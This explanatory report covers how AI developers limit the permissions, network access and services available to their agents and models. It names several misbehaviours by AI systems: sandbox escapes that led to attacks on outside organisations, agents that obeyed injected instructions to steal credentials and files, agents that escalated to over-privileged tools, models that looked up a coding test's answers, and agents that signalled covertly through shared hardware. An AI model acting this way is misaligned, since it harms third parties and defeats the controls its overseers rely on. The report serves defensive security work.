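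The larger change came after the sandbox escape of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reconfigured that environment to reduce standing privileges and remove potentially vulnerable shared services. It too gives no numbers. OpenAI had described least privilege and expiring permissions for its research systems two years earlier, so a good deal of standing access must have fallen outside those mechanisms or been reintroduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a significant restructuring of the research systems since the incident, but it discusses the privileges of models in sandboxes, not those of staff.

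### Broad access to code and documents at OpenAI

According to a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company stored most of its code in a single repository, so anybody with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. They also said OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Some employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and were left thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

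OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and one of the sources also said that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI said the shared repository leaves out critical details of its models, such as the weights, and some of its code. A spokesperson added that the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states.

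The sources are anonymous and OpenAI has an obvious interest in its reply, but the two accounts are compatible. A company can guard its weights closely and still let most engineers read most of its code. Engineers have good reasons to want this access, which lets them reuse each other's work and trace a fault through several systems. But the risk has grown even where permissions haven't changed. Reuters points out that the repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, and that AI agents can now sift through that much material.

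Some evidence also shows how an outsider could benefit. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there gained access to some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security. On 2 November OpenAI announced a further "security sprint", in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models to test its defences.

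In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using or trying to use a hidden device to record conversations in an executive meeting room he wasn't authorised to enter. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*, the complaint also alleges that he used a productivity tool to search for information about meeting rooms and executives' schedules. Reuters, citing a court filing, reports that he allegedly used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to attend meetings with ministers there. The charge itself concerns the recording device, and no court has found any of the allegations true. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

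If the allegation about the searches is correct, just-in-time access to the weights would not have affected them. An AI search tool gives everyone who can use it standing access to whatever it will reveal. If this one returned documents that the engineer could not have opened himself, it was acting on its own permissions instead of his, a flaw known as the confused deputy problem, and the remedy is to make it check the permissions of the person asking. If he could have opened them anyway, the fault lies in the permissions on the documents, and the tool only made them easier to find.

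## Limiting AI agents to the permissions a task needs

An engineer who needs a file of model weights usually knows beforehand and can wait for a colleague to approve access, but an AI agent often finds out what it needs halfway through a task. An agent may also do dozens of tasks a day for different people, alongside thousands of other agents, and together they would make more requests than anyone could review carefully.

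Older access systems also rely on somebody knowing in advance what a program will do. The developer of a phone app lists the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to compare with. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The system could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions, which is safe but loses what the agent has learned. If it keeps the memory, text that a stranger wrote in the issue may influence which permissions the agent gets next.

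### Whose permissions an agent uses

The simplest arrangement is to let an agent log in as the engineer it works for. The company's logs then show the engineer's name whether she or her agent deleted a file, and an administrator who wants to block the agent has to block her too. Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems, but if its permissions are broader than those of the person instructing it, that person may be able to use it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. This is known as the confused deputy problem.

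Delegation avoids this by keeping track of both identities. The agent logs in as itself and also proves for whom it is acting, and the system accepts an action only if both of them may take it. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the user through the organisation operating the agent, the main agent and any helper agents to the tool that finally acts. The organisation may forbid something the user wants, and the user may lack the right to use a tool the organisation offers. In a well-designed chain, each step passes on the same permissions as it received or fewer. If *P*₁ is the set of permissions the user delegates and *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on are the sets further along, then

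*P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ *P*₃ ⊇ …

and a helper at the end can never do more than the user allowed at the start.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, describes how Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work, limits its agent's permissions. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which instead receives a token with reduced rights for that session only. An administrator can revoke the token without affecting the user's account. Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and suggests the answer may be a mixture.

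### One failing test under three arrangements

An engineer at an AI developer might ask an agent to fix a failing test in one code repository. The agent has to read the code, run the test, change a few lines and open a pull request (a proposed change that a colleague reviews). The company could let the agent use all the engineer's rights, give every coding agent the same fixed role, or grant task-scoped permissions, which a system works out for this task and withdraws when it ends.

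| | Engineer's full rights | Fixed role for coding agents | Task-scoped permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent sees | Everything she uses, including email and cloud administration | Code search, editor, test runner, pull requests | The same coding tools |
| Calls the system accepts | Read and change any repository open to her | Read all repositories, propose changes to any | Read one repository, write to one new branch, run its tests |
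| Data that comes back | Any file or message she can read | Code and full test logs from all projects | Code from one repository, logs with credentials removed |
| What a helper agent inherits | A copy of her rights | The whole role | Read access to one test log |

An AI agent is easiest to set up with the full permissions of the engineer who uses it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an assistant connected to GitHub through a common type of access token. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent would need two read-only tools. In a reported attack on this kind of set-up, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. A token that could only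 read that one repository would have prevented this.

In the failing-test example, an attacker could plant the instruction in an error message from an outside software package. The agent has to read error messages to fix the test, and if it obeys this one, it can use the engineer's rights to open the training code, her email or the customer database. A fixed role blocks access to the email and the database. But the role has to cover every test that any coding agent might be asked to fix, so it lets every coding agent read all repositories, and a hijacked agent can still open the training code.

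With task-scoped permissions, the agent has the same coding tools, but the system also checks the arguments, which are the details the agent supplies when it calls a tool. If an editing tool accepts any file name, the agent could use it to change the settings of the build system, whose account may have much wider rights. The company can limit edits to the source folder of one repository. It might also make the test file read-only so that the agent can't get past a failing test by deleting it, though this also prevents the agent from correcting a test that is wrong.

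The data that tools return to an agent needs limits too. Programs sometimes print passwords in their logs by mistake, and an agent that reads such a log gains a credential nobody granted it. A filter can remove strings that look like credentials, but it will probably miss some. If the agent starts a helper to study the log, the helper needs permission to read that file but not to edit code. Anthropic notes that such a helper can shield the main agent from hostile text by passing on only structured facts. This benefit disappears if the main agent trusts the helper's report more than it would have trusted the log, because an attacker who fools the helper can then influence the main agent more easily than through the log itself.

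Task-scoped permissions can easily be too tight. When an engineer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the cause may be a change to a shared library in a repository the agent can't open. The engineer may not have mentioned that library in her request, or even known about it.

### Raising permissions during a task

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes a way to handle such discoveries. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and leases others as it needs them, within limits set by its owner. It pays for each minute it holds a leased permission, out of a budget that slowly refills. The cost per minute is

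*s* × Σ *h* × *w*,

where the sum runs over the leased permissions. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The surcharge *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

The multiplier *s* rises as the session gets closer to combining untrusted text, private data and a channel to the outside, which together let a stranger steal data. If φ is the share of these three that the session already involves, then *s* = 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 for one of them and 3 for two. The system refuses any request that would bring all three together, even if the agent has enough budget for it.

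In the paper's worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its starting permissions let it read public comments, which strangers write, so *s* is 1.5 and reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository opens a channel to the outside and raises *s* to 3. Reading and writing together cost about 14 units a minute, including a small surcharge for the second request. The agent reads for six minutes, writes for another six and gives both permissions back, for a total of 93 units. If it had asked for both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have paid 240. The system shows the agent these prices before it chooses, so it has a reason to read first and ask for write access only once it knows what to change.

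The system still counts private data after the agent loses the right to read it, because the text may still be in the agent's memory. In a second example, a planted instruction makes the agent gather private repositories and try to publish them. The agent gets read access to eight before its budget runs out, but the system refuses publication both before and after withdrawing that access. Helpers share their parent's budget and history, so the agent can't get around the limits by starting a new one. The same rule also blocks legitimate work, so someone who wants to move private code into a public repository needs a special exception.

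These figures come from a short simulation. Parkinson and colleagues chose its settings to illustrate the idea, and they present the scheme as a proposal for others to test. The budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but these are poor measures of harm because a leak can take only a few seconds.

### How much access task scoping removes

Noyan's September 2026 evaluation compares fixed roles with task-scoped permissions on 600 tasks, which a language model wrote for a fictional company with six departments. Each task has a label listing the minimum it needs out of 15 permissions, and independent experts largely agreed with the labels. Noyan weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 by risk, so an agent that holds all 15 scores 31.

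A small language model read each task description and predicted which permissions the agent would need before it started work. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the tasks, which took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor, and tested it on the other 100.

| Arrangement | Average risk score of permissions held | Share of the 31 points removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
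| Department role | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task prediction | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

The share of permissions removed can overstate how well a system works, because it also counts permissions that the tasks needed. A system that denied everything would score 100%. Adding the department role to the task prediction raised the share by 0.2 points, but only by removing a necessary permission from two more tasks. The proportion of remaining permissions that were unnecessary is more informative. Only about 0.53 of the 4.89 points left by the task prediction were unnecessary, so the agents needed most of the permissions they still held.

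False denials are the main weakness. With the strictest setting, the surplus of unnecessary permissions fell to 0.42 points, but 27% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. With the loosest setting, that share fell to 16%, but the surplus rose to 0.97 points. Noyan had committed beforehand to a standard for practical use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a permission and an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) of at least 90%. No setting met both conditions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six worked examples, only 11% of tasks lacked a needed permission in the standard setting, but the surplus was 1.12 points.

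A better predictor may not help much. About a third of the surplus access came from a single permission to read databases, which covers both harmless and confidential tables, so the predictor cannot grant access to the harmless ones alone. Noyan concludes that companies should split such permissions before spending more on the predictor.

Noyan also tested fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and making web requests. The rules removed nothing when the task prediction was working. When he switched the prediction off, they cut the risk scores of three departments' roles by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in a forbidden pair. The rules had removed one permission because the role also contained the other. Checking for the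 combination at the moment of use should avoid most of these denials, but he has not tried it.

The evaluation contains no attacks, so it doesn't measure how many of them task scoping would prevent. An attacker who can edit the task description could also get the predictor to grant too much. Noyan didn't measure delay either. Published speeds for similar models suggest a delay of between a few hundredths of a second and a second per task, which hardly matters for work that takes minutes. Resolving false denials would take far more time. If a company's agents did 1,000 such tasks a day, 230 would lack a permission they needed. At five minutes each (an invented figure), resolving these would take about 19 hours of staff time a day.

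### Agents that pick the more powerful tool

An agent's permissions may still allow it several ways to do the same thing. To change an employee's manager, for instance, it could submit the ordinary personnel form or write directly to the staff database, bypassing the checks. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios of this sort for *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job alone. An ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent calls it. The agent has five turns, and using a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones counts as a violation.

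Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites this result as a reason to show agents the drawbacks of their permissions. Rates ranged from under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

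General safety training did not reliably help. Training agents to refuse harmful requests cut one small model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its violation rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes some sense, since the tasks contained no harmful requests to refuse. Training aimed specifically at privilege did better, lowering Qwen3-8B's violation rate to 27%.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models, seven of which were in the original study. Some results differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9% and DeepSeek-v3.2 from 31.8% to 18.6%, while Qwen3.5-397B rose from 33.3% to 38.4%. Of the seven shared models, four exceeded 30% in the first study and two in the second. The order in which the tools appear and the way a provider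 runs the model may explain part of the difference. The figure of six in 11 therefore describes particular models in a particular set-up, and it would be unwise to apply it to agents in general.

The rerun also found that the original measure misses much of the unnecessary use of powerful tools. It counts no violation when an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though every ordinary tool works on the second call. Kimi K2.5 had a violation rate of 18.0% but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

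Parkinson and colleagues mainly tested whether it helps to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. They labeled each tool's description with its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10, and also tried a written instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. The table shows the percentages of scenarios for Qwen3.5-397B, the model whose safe completions increased most.

| What the agent received | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
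|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Labels | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
| Both | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, as the agent tried the ordinary ones first and then escalated anyway. The instruction did more, presumably because it also advised the agent to retry a failed tool. Labels giving only a tool's typical response time, which is irrelevant to privilege, didn't reduce violations on any of the eight models, so the information about privilege itself made the difference. Even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used an unnecessarily powerful tool in about four out of ten scenarios. The researchers therefore treat labels as a supplement to enforcement outside the model by systems such as AgenTRIM, which restricts the tools available at each step.

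Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without extra guidance, usually because it tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. A newer Claude model was already available and had drafted the privilege labels, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's agents at the time.

The researchers also tested two small Qwen3 models without tool errors and found that errors drove most of the escalation in those models. They used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when every tool worked the first time, compared with violation rates of 56.6% and 63.4% when the ordinary tools failed first. Task-scoped permissions could lead to similar escalation, because an agent may treat a false denial like a tool failure and look for a more powerful tool. Nobody has tested whether this happens, and the errors in these scenarios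 were temporary faults, not refusals. It would be sensible for a system that denies a request to give the reason and name a permitted alternative, as the leasing proposal recommends.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI limit their agents

Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 post that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May such access was routine, because developers got more done with it. The post describes the limits on Anthropic's products in detail but doesn't list the permissions of its internal agents, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic grants those permissions task by task.

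Anthropic's experience with Claude Code, its programming agent, shows why the company moved away from asking users for approval. At first the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they received more. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can change files in its project folder without asking but has no network access by default. The sandbox cut approval requests by 84%.

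Anthropic has also built an automatic mode in which a model reviews the agent's commands. The model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. If the blocks were independent, a task with 100 harmless commands would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. The company recommends the mode as an additional layer inside a sandbox.

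OpenAI uses similar defaults for Codex, its programming agent. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, specifies an isolated environment with network access turned off and file changes limited to the current project. These defaults are the same for every task, like the permissions of a fixed role. An agent fixing a test can't change files in other projects, but it can change any file in its own, including the test.

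### Whether withholding a credential is enough

Noyan argues that even a very capable agent can't misuse a credential it lacks. This is true of that credential, but a company cares about what it protects, and an agent may find another credential or another way to reach the same data.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. The prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials on the employee's computer and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Nobody had deliberately granted the agent those credentials, but they were in a folder it could read. Because the instruction came from the user, a safeguard that detects departures from the user's wishes could not have caught it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment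 would have helped, by keeping the file out of reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

The company then discussed the working prompt on Slack, until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Any of them might have followed the prompt. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the conversation to detect whether an agent picked up the text.

In another case, an outside researcher showed that an attacker could steal a user's files through Claude Cowork by supplying his own key. Cowork could connect to Anthropic's service because it needs that connection to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. This happened even though the sandbox worked as designed and the user's credentials stayed outside the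 virtual machine. Anthropic fixed the problem by letting through only requests that carry the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works from inside the virtual machine.

An agent can also reach data through tools that have their own credentials. The guarantees of Parkinson and colleagues' leasing scheme apply only if every action the agent can take goes through the system that issues permissions. They call this their most demanding assumption, because a tool may keep an old token or use a powerful account that the issuing system has no record of. In the failing-test example, an agent that isn't allowed to read the model weights can still write a test that reads them if the test runner's service account has access.

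A developer that puts a more capable model behind its internal agents has to search again for overlooked routes to its model weights, even if it hasn't changed any permissions. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal. It also reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Suppose a company has overlooked ten routes to its weights, and a weak agent trying to reach them has a 1% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. That agent would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one route. An agent with a 20% chance of finding each route would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one.

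## Blocking connections by default and checking identity between services

An agent can use an overlooked route to the model weights only if it can connect to each system along it. On many company networks it can, because services accept connections from any machine on the same network. An internal wiki may show its pages to every computer in the building without a password, and a database may accept commands from any internal address. Being on the network then grants access that isn't on any list of permissions.

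If a hypothetical company runs 500 internal services and each can contact all the others, there are 500 × 499 = 249,500 possible one-way connections. Suppose each service needs to contact only six others. Default-deny networking, which blocks every connection except those a rule allows, would cut the total to 3,000.

An intruder may still be able to reach many services. From one service he can contact six others, from those up to 36 more, and from those up to 216, for a total of up to 258 within three steps. But he has to take over each service before he can use its connections. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each service he controls leads to 0.6 further takeovers on average, and he ends up with about 1.5 services beyond the first. On the open network, he could attack all 499 other services at once and expect to take over about 50 in the first round. With more than ten allowed connections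 per service, each takeover would lead to more than one other on average, and the intrusion would keep growing. These estimates assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, so a flaw shared by many services would make the result much worse.

### One connection, step by step

In the earlier example of an agent fixing a failing test, the test runner might need a component from the company's package registry. When it tries to connect, a filter intercepts the request. Engineers put the filter outside the test runner's sandbox, on the host machine or in the network equipment, so that an agent that takes over the test runner can't change the filter's rules.

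The filter drops a request unless a rule covers its combination of source, destination and connection type. Rules usually apply in one direction only, so the test runner may be able to open a connection to the registry even if the registry can't open one back.

If a rule exists, both programs have to prove their identity. Each has a digital certificate, which states its name and is signed by an authority that both recognise, and a matching private key that it does not share. The test runner uses its key to sign data unique to this connection, and the registry checks the signature against the certificate. The registry proves its identity in the same way. Without that check, an impostor could pose as the registry and supply a component containing malicious code. A network address is poor proof of identity, because the scheduling software may give the same address to a different job an hour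 later.

The registry then has to check whether the test runner is allowed to do what it requested. For example, the registry might let test runners download components but not publish new ones. If permission depends on who started the test, the request must also include the identities of the agent and the engineer, as in any delegation.

The filter and the registry record the request and their decisions in a log that the test runner can't alter. Refusals are often the most useful entries. If a test runner that has only ever contacted the registry tries to open the weight store, someone has either misconfigured it or taken control of it.

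NIST describes this approach in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207, 2020), where "zero trust" means that a request doesn't get access just because it comes from inside the network. The table compares this approach with a network that trusts anything already inside it.

| What a hijacked test runner tries | Network that trusts the inside | Default-deny with identity checks |
|---|---|---|
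| Connect to the weight store | The connection opens, and only the store's own login, if it has one, protects the weights | The filter finds no rule and drops the request |
| Pose as the build system | Works wherever a service relies on addresses | Fails without the build system's private key |
| Publish a component in the registry | Works unless the registry restricts its callers | The registry refuses |
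| Send code to an outside address | Works if outbound traffic is open | The filter finds no rule and drops the request |
| Download a component with hidden instructions in it | Works | Works |

### Anthropic's clusters

Companies have traditionally worried most about inbound connections, and have often left outbound traffic open so that staff can browse the web and software can fetch updates. For an AI developer, outbound traffic is at least as dangerous, because a thief has to get the model weights out and a model acting outside its permissions needs a connection before it can harm anyone outside the company.

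As part of the security effort it began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. Anthropic doesn't say in its account how many exceptions to the block there are or who approves them, and the block's value depends heavily on both. For example, an exception for a large cloud storage provider would let a program send files to any customer's account there, including a thief's, unless the exception also specified which account.

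In November 2026 the company went further by setting up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive frontier models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The clusters are meant to make it harder for hackers to steal the models' weights and the technology behind them. The company also plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, meaning its unpublished methods for building models.

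A separate cluster is easier to check than a large network with thousands of rules between pairs of services, because engineers can concentrate on the few links that cross the cluster's edge. This barrier guards against both intrusion by hackers and escape by models. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reported in October that Anthropic had also recently begun restricting internet access for its newest models.

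### When one setting is the only barrier

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the July disclosures to a misunderstanding with an outside partner, Irregular. The misunderstanding left internet access open on machines that the models' instructions described as offline. No other safeguard blocked the connections, so Claude models got into the production systems of three organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until a late-July review of runs going back to April.

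Anthropic says that its internal security "was not a contributing factor". This is plausible for its own network, since the evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. But Anthropic was responsible for how it tested its models, and it acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

If engineers using default-deny rules forget to allow a connection that a program needs, the program fails and somebody complains. A connection they leave open by mistake is harder to notice because everything still works. Anthropic had to search 141,006 evaluation runs to find the six in which models had gained unauthorised access. It also checked its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

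Anthropic now asks partners who test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model's own interface, with the keys for that interface stored outside the test environment. To find any open paths before the evaluation starts, partners should also have the model itself try to escape, without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic advises them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false, as they were in July.

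Anthropic has also added a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Like any defence that has to recognise bad behaviour, it will sometimes fail, but an incorrect network setting doesn't disable it.

### OpenAI's requirements of August 2026

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls on 7 August, including isolated testing environments and restricted network and tool access. The company had just concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's definition, a model with such capabilities could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

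Eleven days later, OpenAI described two requirements in more detail. Any workload that runs model-written or other untrusted code needs a stronger sandbox. So does software that an attacker could compromise through the model's output. A program that grades a model's answers might fall under this rule because it has to open the model's output.

OpenAI also says it designed its controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not, by itself, give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. Engineers could check this by working out what an intruder could reach from each workload and service without defeating another barrier. The design fails if the intruder could reach the internet from any of them.

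It matters that the standard includes supporting services. The news site The Stack reports that Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, warned in a talk on building sandboxes for agents that models might be overzealous in trying to help and try to take full control of the machine they run on. In the site's view, while he and his colleagues were strengthening the sandbox, nobody paid enough attention to a vulnerable link across its perimeter, and that link was the weak point in the July attack on Hugging Face.

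A design that meets the August standard can still fail if a setting is wrong. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration to get out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had begun to implement its requirements only weeks before, so the incident is weak evidence about how well they work when complete. As in Anthropic's case, a configuration mistake opened a path that the designers believed was closed.

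### Training without the internet

OpenAI paused frontier training after that incident and resumed it on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says that frontier models now train without access to the live internet. The company based this decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the block will last until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate.

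Models still have to learn to browse and search, so OpenAI built what it calls an offline world from saved and indexed web pages. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), agents in training have web browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but none of these connects to the live internet. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved. The company says that neither training nor most testing needs the internet.

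When a model reads saved pages, its requests never leave the cluster, and nobody has to judge which websites are safe. Allowing a list of harmless websites would have been less drastic, but many sites accept text as well as supply it. A model that can read a forum may also be able to post there, and a site that stores code for programmers to read will also store code that a model uploads.

The policy covers training and most testing, but not the finished product. Customers want agents that work on the live web, so a model trained under this policy first encounters it later. According to OpenAI, alignment and system-level controls matter more than sandboxing at that stage.

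### Sandbox, virtual machine and perimeter

In November, OpenAI named three layers that contain models during research: sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters.

Many sandboxes rely on the host machine's operating system to limit which files the model's code can open and which programs it can start. A flaw in that operating system may let code escape and take control of the machine and everything else running on it.

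A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a model that takes control of that system still has to break out of the simulated computer. The software that runs the simulation can have flaws too, but it usually offers fewer points of attack than a full operating system. In his talk, Bhardwaj argued for using microVMs, small virtual machines that start quickly, rather than containers, which share the host's operating system.

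The perimeter lies outside the machine, so a model that escapes both the sandbox and the virtual machine controls a computer in a cluster that still has no route to the internet. OpenAI mentions a cloud perimeter as well as a network one, presumably because cloud providers offer storage and other services through their own internal systems. A program might use these services to copy data to an account outside the company without using the internet, so the company also needs rules about which cloud accounts its machines may use.

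OpenAI has tested the layers by having teams of agents, powered by its most cyber-capable models, look for weaknesses. According to a company statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, the agents found unknown vulnerabilities and ways out of virtual machines, but no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This result is encouraging, though it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use or would set off an alarm, and it depends partly on the monitors as well as the barriers. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a stronger model might do better.

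The agents also found a way to signal to each other through hardware they shared. Network rules don't apply to these signals because they don't use a network connection. Running the agents on separate machines would remove the shared hardware but use the machines less efficiently.

### Harm through allowed connections

A filter allows or blocks a connection based on its source, destination and type, so it usually can't distinguish a routine report from a stolen file. An identity check doesn't help if an intruder has taken over a service, because the service still has its own key and passes the check. The file theft that a researcher demonstrated in Claude Cowork went through a connection that had to stay open.

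Limiting how fast data can leave over an allowed connection protects model weights much better than it protects algorithmic secrets. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and a logging connection can carry one megabyte a second. An intruder who hides the weights in the logs needs about 11.6 days to copy them. If the company caps the connection at 10 kilobytes a second, copying them takes more than three years. But a description of a new training method might fill only 10 kilobytes, which would take one second to send even with the cap. Protecting algorithmic secrets, as Anthropic wants to do in its restricted clusters, therefore depends more on limiting who can read them.

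Harm can also occur without a forbidden connection. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that alters a program stored in the user's project. If the user's editor later runs that program, the program runs outside the sandbox with the user's permissions.

Blocking connections by default can do little when a task requires internet access. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says the model was running without cyber safeguards and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Evaluators who need to grant such access have to rely on the model not to take unauthorised actions and on monitoring that can stop a run in time.

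Even an offline cluster needs some connections for its operators to run it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept a few for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services.

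## Removing internal applications and shared services

A connected service needs permissions, network rules and patches for as long as it runs, and engineers can get any of these wrong. Application pruning, the removal of services a company doesn't need, ends this upkeep. Removing an old application completely takes some work, because it usually has accounts, keys, network rules and copies of data in several other systems, and these may remain usable after its web page is gone.

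### From inventory to deletion

Suppose a researcher built a dashboard three years ago to compare training runs and has since moved to another team. The dashboard has a service account that reads the store of training results.

Engineers have to find an internal application before they can remove it. The official register may well leave it out, so they also check which machines accept connections, what the cloud providers charge for and which programs use the company's login system. They should list every running copy. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI records agents exchanging messages through two copies of one internal package service, and an inventory that gave only the product's name would have missed one of them.

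The dashboard then needs an owner who can decide whether the company still needs it. If nobody claims it within, for example, 30 days, it goes on the list for removal. Unclaimed applications are removed because nobody looks after them, even though keeping them may feel safer.

Engineers next check the usage logs. These can be misleading, because a monitoring program that opens the dashboard every minute makes it look busy long after researchers have stopped using it. Engineers therefore count the people and jobs that use the results, and allow for rare but urgent uses, as they do with permissions.

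Other programs may also depend on the dashboard, such as a weekly script that copies figures from it into a report. Network logs show which machines connect to it. AI models can also help find dependencies. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has used its own models to look for unintended connections between systems. The dashboard may itself depend on other systems, and if it is the only program that still uses an old database, the company can remove both.

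Engineers then shut the dashboard down temporarily. They block connections to it and suspend its credentials, but leave the program and its data in place so that they can restore it within minutes. A one-week shutdown has only about a 23% chance of interrupting a job that runs once a month, and about a 2% chance of interrupting one that runs once a year. A one-month shutdown is long enough to interrupt monthly jobs, but engineers still have to ask about annual ones.

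If nobody complains, they revoke everything the dashboard used: its service account, keys, certificates, the tokens that users granted it, and the network rules that allowed its connections. If a forgotten rule still allows connections from the dashboard's old address, the next program to receive that address can connect to the results store.

The company also has to delete the dashboard's data, including copies in backups and in its search index, unless the law or an investigation requires keeping it. OpenAI preserved the storage of a compromised service when it took the service offline in July 2026. Only the investigators should be able to read a copy kept for an investigation.

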